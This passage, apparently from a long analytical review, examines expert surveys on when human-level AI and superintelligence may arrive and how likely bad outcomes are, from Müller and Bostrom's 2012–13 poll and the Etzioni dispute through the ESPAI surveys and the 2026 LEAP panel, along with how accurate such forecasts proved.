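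The complaint about missing details could apply at most to Bostrom's book, because the survey chapter, published three months before Etzioni's article, gives each group's response rate and reproduces the questionnaire and the letter. The complaint about Greece is weak too. The PT-AI conference took place there, but its participants answered online a year later, and the Greek association supplied only 26 answers. Those 26 respondents were among the least worried, and without them the pooled probability of a bad outcome would rise from 31% to about 33%.

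Etzioni's demand for leading researchers was more justified, since only 29 of the survey's 170 answers came from the most cited authors. In March 2016 the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted a definition of superintelligence from Bostrom's book and asked when "we will achieve" it, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% "never". Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that 92.5% considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

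The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, whose chapter on rationality appears in the same volume as the survey, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell was not a neutral party, since he had answered both surveys and, in his comment on Müller and Bostrom's, had told the field that it was "time to grow up". But their main objection is correct. Etzioni's headline was about a threat to humanity, and he had not asked the Fellows about one. Russell himself had ticked "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Treating that answer as a lack of concern assumes that nobody worries about anything more than 25 years away, and Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the same reasoning would dismiss climate change.

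They also argued that the two surveys agree, and the numbers support this. If probabilities rise in a straight line between the points given, a respondent who gave the TOP100 group's median answer every time put the chance of HLMI by 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's poll, at about 36%. The same respondent put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI at 50%, so the chance of superintelligence by 2041 was at most 18%. Anyone who believed this and had to pick one of Etzioni's four boxes would have picked "more than 25 years". The boxes gave no way to report the 18%, which is the part of the answer that matters to someone worried about risk.

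Dafoe and Russell overreached in places. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the top 100 researchers and that more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. They did not mention that only 29 had responded, so "more than half" could mean 15 people. The chapter gives only the group's mean, 21%, which is consistent with their claim but doesn't confirm it. They also suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence "inevitable". But the experts had only picked a date in answer to a question that begins "When do you think we will", which is a much weaker claim than inevitability.

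Neither side gave much weight to the 25% who chose "never", perhaps the poll's most interesting result. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% chose "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because superintelligence is a much higher standard than HLMI, but a gap that size is what one would expect if outright sceptics had chosen not to take part in the earlier survey.

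Etzioni answered on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said his article had offered unique data. He did not explain how a question about dates could show what the Fellows thought about danger.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

Both sides in that exchange assumed that the best AI researchers are the right people to ask. Some respondents were less sure. Rolf Pfeifer found it "extremely hard to provide informed answers that go beyond mere guessing". Benjamin Kuipers compared AI with David Hilbert's programme to mechanise mathematics, which looked far more plausible in 1900 than in 1935, after Kurt Gödel had shown that it faced an unforeseen barrier. Kuipers meant that AI could meet an equally unexpected obstacle, though he did not think Gödel's theorem itself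 stood in the way.

Researchers may also predict human-level AI too early, because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to go into the field, and those most hopeful about human-level machines are more likely to choose AGI. Sam Freed, another respondent, said he would not be in the field if he were not "strongly optimistic".

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by Katja Grace's project AI Impacts, tries to estimate the size of this effect by comparing public predictions from different groups. It finds that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, and that people outside the field expected it several decades later still. AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the bias, since AGI researchers may be more optimistic partly because they know something others do not. The evidence is also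 thin, with only 13 statements by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers since 2000. The corresponding gap in Müller and Bostrom's survey, between the AGI conference group and the TOP100 group, was ten years.

AI Impacts suggests that expert forecasts of AI may still be informative as a group, even though individual forecasts differ by up to a century and many of them must therefore be badly wrong. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that experts predict some things very well, such as the outcomes of chemical reactions, but that AI seems to share several features with fields where experts predict badly.

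More recent evidence suggests an error in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on the subjects and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the results for the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by then. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had put at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. Knowledge of the field seems to have helped here, though the experts still thought these outcomes unlikely. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and individually they failed to beat a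 simple rule that extended the current trend.

These forecasts covered about three years and were mostly of test scores, so they are weak evidence on whether 2040 is a good guess for HLMI. The institute found no link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the only dates that have passed are the four groups' medians for a 10% chance of HLMI, which ranged from 2020 to 2024. Even if everyone agreed that HLMI had not arrived by then, that would be consistent with the forecasts, which gave it only a 10% chance.

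## What the survey was taken to show, and what later surveys found

Müller and Bostrom end their chapter by calling for research into the effects of superintelligence. They first argue for this research from the survey results, then give an argument that does not depend on those results.

### The closing argument

The first version starts from three claims about what experts believe:

1. AI systems will probably reach "overall human ability" by 2040–50, and very likely by 2075.
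2. From there, the chance of reaching superintelligence is 10% within 2 years and 75% within 30.
3. The chance that this turns out bad or extremely bad for humanity is 31%.

Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts think superintelligence is likely within a few decades and quite possibly bad for humanity, and that this is reason enough to study its impact "before it is too late".

All three claims come from the survey, but each somewhat overstates the answers. Being able to do most professions is less than "overall human ability", the 75% is well above the TOP100 group's 50%, and the 31% estimate concerned HLMI, not superintelligence.

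The conclusion also needs two premises that Müller and Bostrom leave unstated. The first is that expert opinion is a decent guide to the future. They can't easily insist on this, because they had just told readers that they were not trying to get "well-founded predictions". The second is that research started decades ahead would reduce the danger, and they included nothing about that in the questionnaire.

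The first gap is not very serious, because the conclusion is so modest. If a reader trusts only the TOP100 group and halves its 8% estimate for existential catastrophe because experts forecast badly, the chance of catastrophe if HLMI arrives is still 4%. That would justify some research if it had any chance of helping. The second gap matters more, because research that would do no good isn't justified however likely catastrophe is.

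Müller and Bostrom then put the argument "more modestly". They know of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI will stop, though further progress might need deep new insights, and no compelling reason to think that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity. They conclude that people should investigate the risks. Neither premise depends on the survey.

The argument is also weaker than it looks. Progress could continue for centuries without producing a superintelligence, and the lack of a compelling reason to rule something out shows little, since the same is true of many disasters that nobody studies. The argument works only if the chance of superintelligence is more than negligible. The survey does help here, because it shows that many people who know the field do not consider the chance negligible.

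Later surveys measured directly whether researchers agreed with the conclusion. In 2016, 47% of machine learning researchers thought AI safety should have a higher priority than it then had. In the survey behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% did. That survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so a respondent could agree without having superintelligence in mind. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development, a much bigger demand than the one in the chapter.

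### Bostrom's weak conclusion

Bostrom (2014) had already used the same results more cautiously in *Superintelligence*. He kept the survey's definition of HLMI but expanded the abbreviation to "human-level machine intelligence", although he and Müller had avoided "human-level" in the questionnaire for fear of putting respondents off. The change could not affect the answers, but readers of the book may well picture a machine with the full range of human abilities, when respondents had judged only whether it could do most jobs.

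Bostrom recommended taking the results with "some grains of salt", because the samples were small and might not represent experts in general. He also thought the medians gave too little probability to late dates, and that a 10% chance of HLMI still not existing by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. Counting the "never" answers would partly answer this objection, since it would move the 90% date to about 2100. He thought superintelligence was more likely to follow soon after HLMI than the respondents did, and he put more probability on extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

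Bostrom writes that the surveys "hint at a weak conclusion" rather than support a strong one. He thinks it may be reasonable to believe that HLMI has a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. Superintelligence might follow fairly soon after, and the outcome could be anything from extremely good to human extinction. At the very least, he writes, the topic deserves a closer look.

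The book's claim is much weaker than the chapter's claim that experts think superintelligence is likely within a few decades. The two works differ even though they share an author and a data set, and the book came out two years earlier. The book's claim is better supported because it would hold under almost any reweighting of the four groups.

### How other writers used the figures

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) with the survey. He used only the TOP100 group's figures, describing them as the views of the world's most cited living AI scientists. This choice was scrupulous in one way, because the group's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe was 8%, and the pooled estimate of 18% would have better suited an article about AI risk. But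 he did not mention that only 29 of the 100 had replied. He also wrote that they expected superintelligence within a few decades of HLMI, although their median probability for 30 years was at most 50%.

Muehlhauser then supplied the premise missing from the chapter's argument, which was that making HLMI safe would probably take several decades. He wrote that he and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, but wanted research to begin anyway for this reason. On this view, neither the exact date nor the survey matters much.

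One reviewer of Bostrom's book made a plainer mistake, writing that about 10 percent of AI researchers expected human-level AI within ten years. The survey's 10% is a probability, not a share of respondents. Half of those who gave a year put the date for a 10% chance of HLMI at 2022 or earlier, which means they saw a 90% chance that it would not exist by the year they gave. A graph in the chapter suggests that roughly one respondent in ten put the date for a 50% chance at about 2020 or earlier, so the reviewer's figure may be roughly right by accident.

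Other errors came from copying. The AI Impacts summary of the poll gives the wrong dates for the TOP100 group, so the most cited researchers appear to agree exactly with the AGI conference group on the date for a 50% chance, when they were ten years apart. The summary also gives the PT-AI group's response rate as 43%, but 43 was the number of respondents, and the rate was 49%.

The survey is still cited. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites it through Bostrom's book for the claim that the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040–2050. Sarma and colleagues list the chapter among the field's expert surveys, under its publication date of 2016, in their 2026 review of AGI forecasting for the research organisation RAND. They rely on a much larger survey from 2023 for current expert opinion.

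### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

That larger survey belongs to a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016. Unlike the 2012–13 poll, ESPAI samples a defined population, researchers who have published at leading AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when the organisers expanded from two venues to six. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions stayed nearly identical, so answers can be compared across years.

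Grace's team also took more trouble over bias. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, for which the team kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered to pay respondents. Both measures should help recruit people like Dreyfus, who might otherwise have refused on seeing the subject. The team also randomly assigned respondents different question wordings. Some named a year for each probability, as in the 2012–13 poll, and others named a probability for each of several years. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years, which is as large as the gap between any two of the groups polled by Müller and Bostrom, who used only one wording.

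ESPAI's stricter standard for HLMI requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI as 2061 in the 2016 survey and, on preliminary figures, 2059 in the 2022 survey. The expected date therefore moved two years earlier. AI Impacts describes the timeline as about eight years shorter, 37 years instead of 45, but this includes the six years that passed between the surveys.

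The forecast moved much further a year later. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They answered in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, which probably contributed a lot to the change.

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years after the equivalent date for HLMI. This gap is very odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. Different people answered the two questions, so respondents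 need not have contradicted themselves. Still, if asking about occupations instead of tasks can move the answer by decades, a date from any one wording deserves little trust, including the wording of Müller and Bostrom's question, which was about professions.

In 2026 AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle sums up the respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

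### The 2026 panel, and why the dates do not form a trend

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's wave of April and May 2026, which asked about AGI. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much as a human, and it need not do any physical work.

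The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates are conditional, a respondent who gave all the median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% only around 2057, assuming it rises linearly between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

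| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 answers from four groups | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2059 (preliminary) |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
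| ESPAI 2023, full automation | Part of the same sample | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Nearly all non-physical work, better than 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates in the table don't necessarily show that experts became much more sceptical by 2016, changed their minds by 2023 and then had slight doubts. The 2040 date is for a much easier target than the 2061 date, and it came from a group that included AGI enthusiasts. The LEAP date depends on a condition that the others lack.

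The dates are different kinds of statistic. Müller and Bostrom took the median of the years that people gave. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an ESPAI date comes from fitting a probability curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and that both steps require judgement. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, gives a median answer of 100 years for a 50% chance of full automation, which is 2116, the same year as the 2023 figure. But because this is a simple median, the match does not show that opinion stood still. The only fair comparison in the table is within the ESPAI series, where the date for HLMI clearly came forward between 2022 and 2023.

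### Good and bad outcomes in the later surveys

The question about humanity can be compared more closely, because ESPAI kept its wording and five outcomes almost unchanged. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the means of 2,704 responses. The two good outcomes got 23% and 29%, within a point of the pooled figures from 2012–13. The worst outcome got 9%, half the earlier pooled figure of 18% and close to the TOP100 group's 8%. ESPAI sets a higher standard for HLMI and uses human extinction, rather than existential catastrophe, as its example of "extremely bad". Despite these differences, the result is good evidence that the two conference groups had made the pooled 18% unrepresentative of AI researchers in general.

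The 2016 respondents were also doubtful about the step from HLMI to superintelligence. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that half of them thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and only 29% thought it likely or quite likely. Yet the median respondent gave an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within 30 years of HLMI. Perhaps many expected machines to transform the economy without redesigning themselves.

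ESPAI's results have been as easy to oversimplify in a headline as Müller and Bostrom's. In January 2024, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts, news stories reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% is a median. On one version of the question, which also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* cites a third statistic from the same survey, that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. All three figures are correct, so a writer can make the risk seem larger or smaller by choosing among them.

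The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly adapted version of that question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median answer was in the range of 40–60%, about ten times the researchers' median. Neither this audience nor the attendees of the 2012 conference on AGI and its risks were a representative sample of AI researchers.

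### The forecasts seen from late 2026

The passing of 2022 is slightly relevant to the survey's 10% forecast, though it does not refute it. A respondent who gave the pooled median dates, and whose probabilities rose in a straight line between them, would have given HLMI a 19% chance of existing by 2026. If it does not exist by then, and the respondent has learned nothing else since 2012, they should move their date for a 50% chance from 2040 to about 2048.

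But most of the other things they would have learned point the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd was one of the forecasters, and more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

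The worst miss was in the 2024 ESPAI, where the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the respondents answered, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The median forecast was about 28 years too late, on a question in the respondents' own field.

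Todd blames his errors partly on uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. His forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Superforecasters seem to have adjusted as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 wave, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

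These results do not show that HLMI is equally far ahead of schedule. Most of the forecasts were about benchmarks and revenue, where progress is easy to measure. Todd points out that forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right. The results also do not refute Bostrom's complaint about late dates, because it concerned the part of the curve after 2075, and fast progress in mathematics and software is compatible with a long wait for robots that can do plumbing.

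Whether HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's sense already exists depends on how their definition is read. If "most professions" means the work that most people do, it does not yet exist, because so much of that work is physical. If software needs only to match a typical person in most kinds of desk work, the answer is much less clear. Current systems are far better than a typical professional at some of the hardest parts of such jobs, but a profession also includes long projects, work with colleagues and responsibility for the result. The lack of a large effect on employment does not rule out HLMI, because the definition concerns what machines can do, not whether employers use them.

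Some forecasters now expect much faster change than the LEAP experts do. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. The forecast followed an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. A superhuman AI researcher would not by itself meet the 2012 definition, because it covers only one profession, but that profession builds the AI systems that could do the work of the others.
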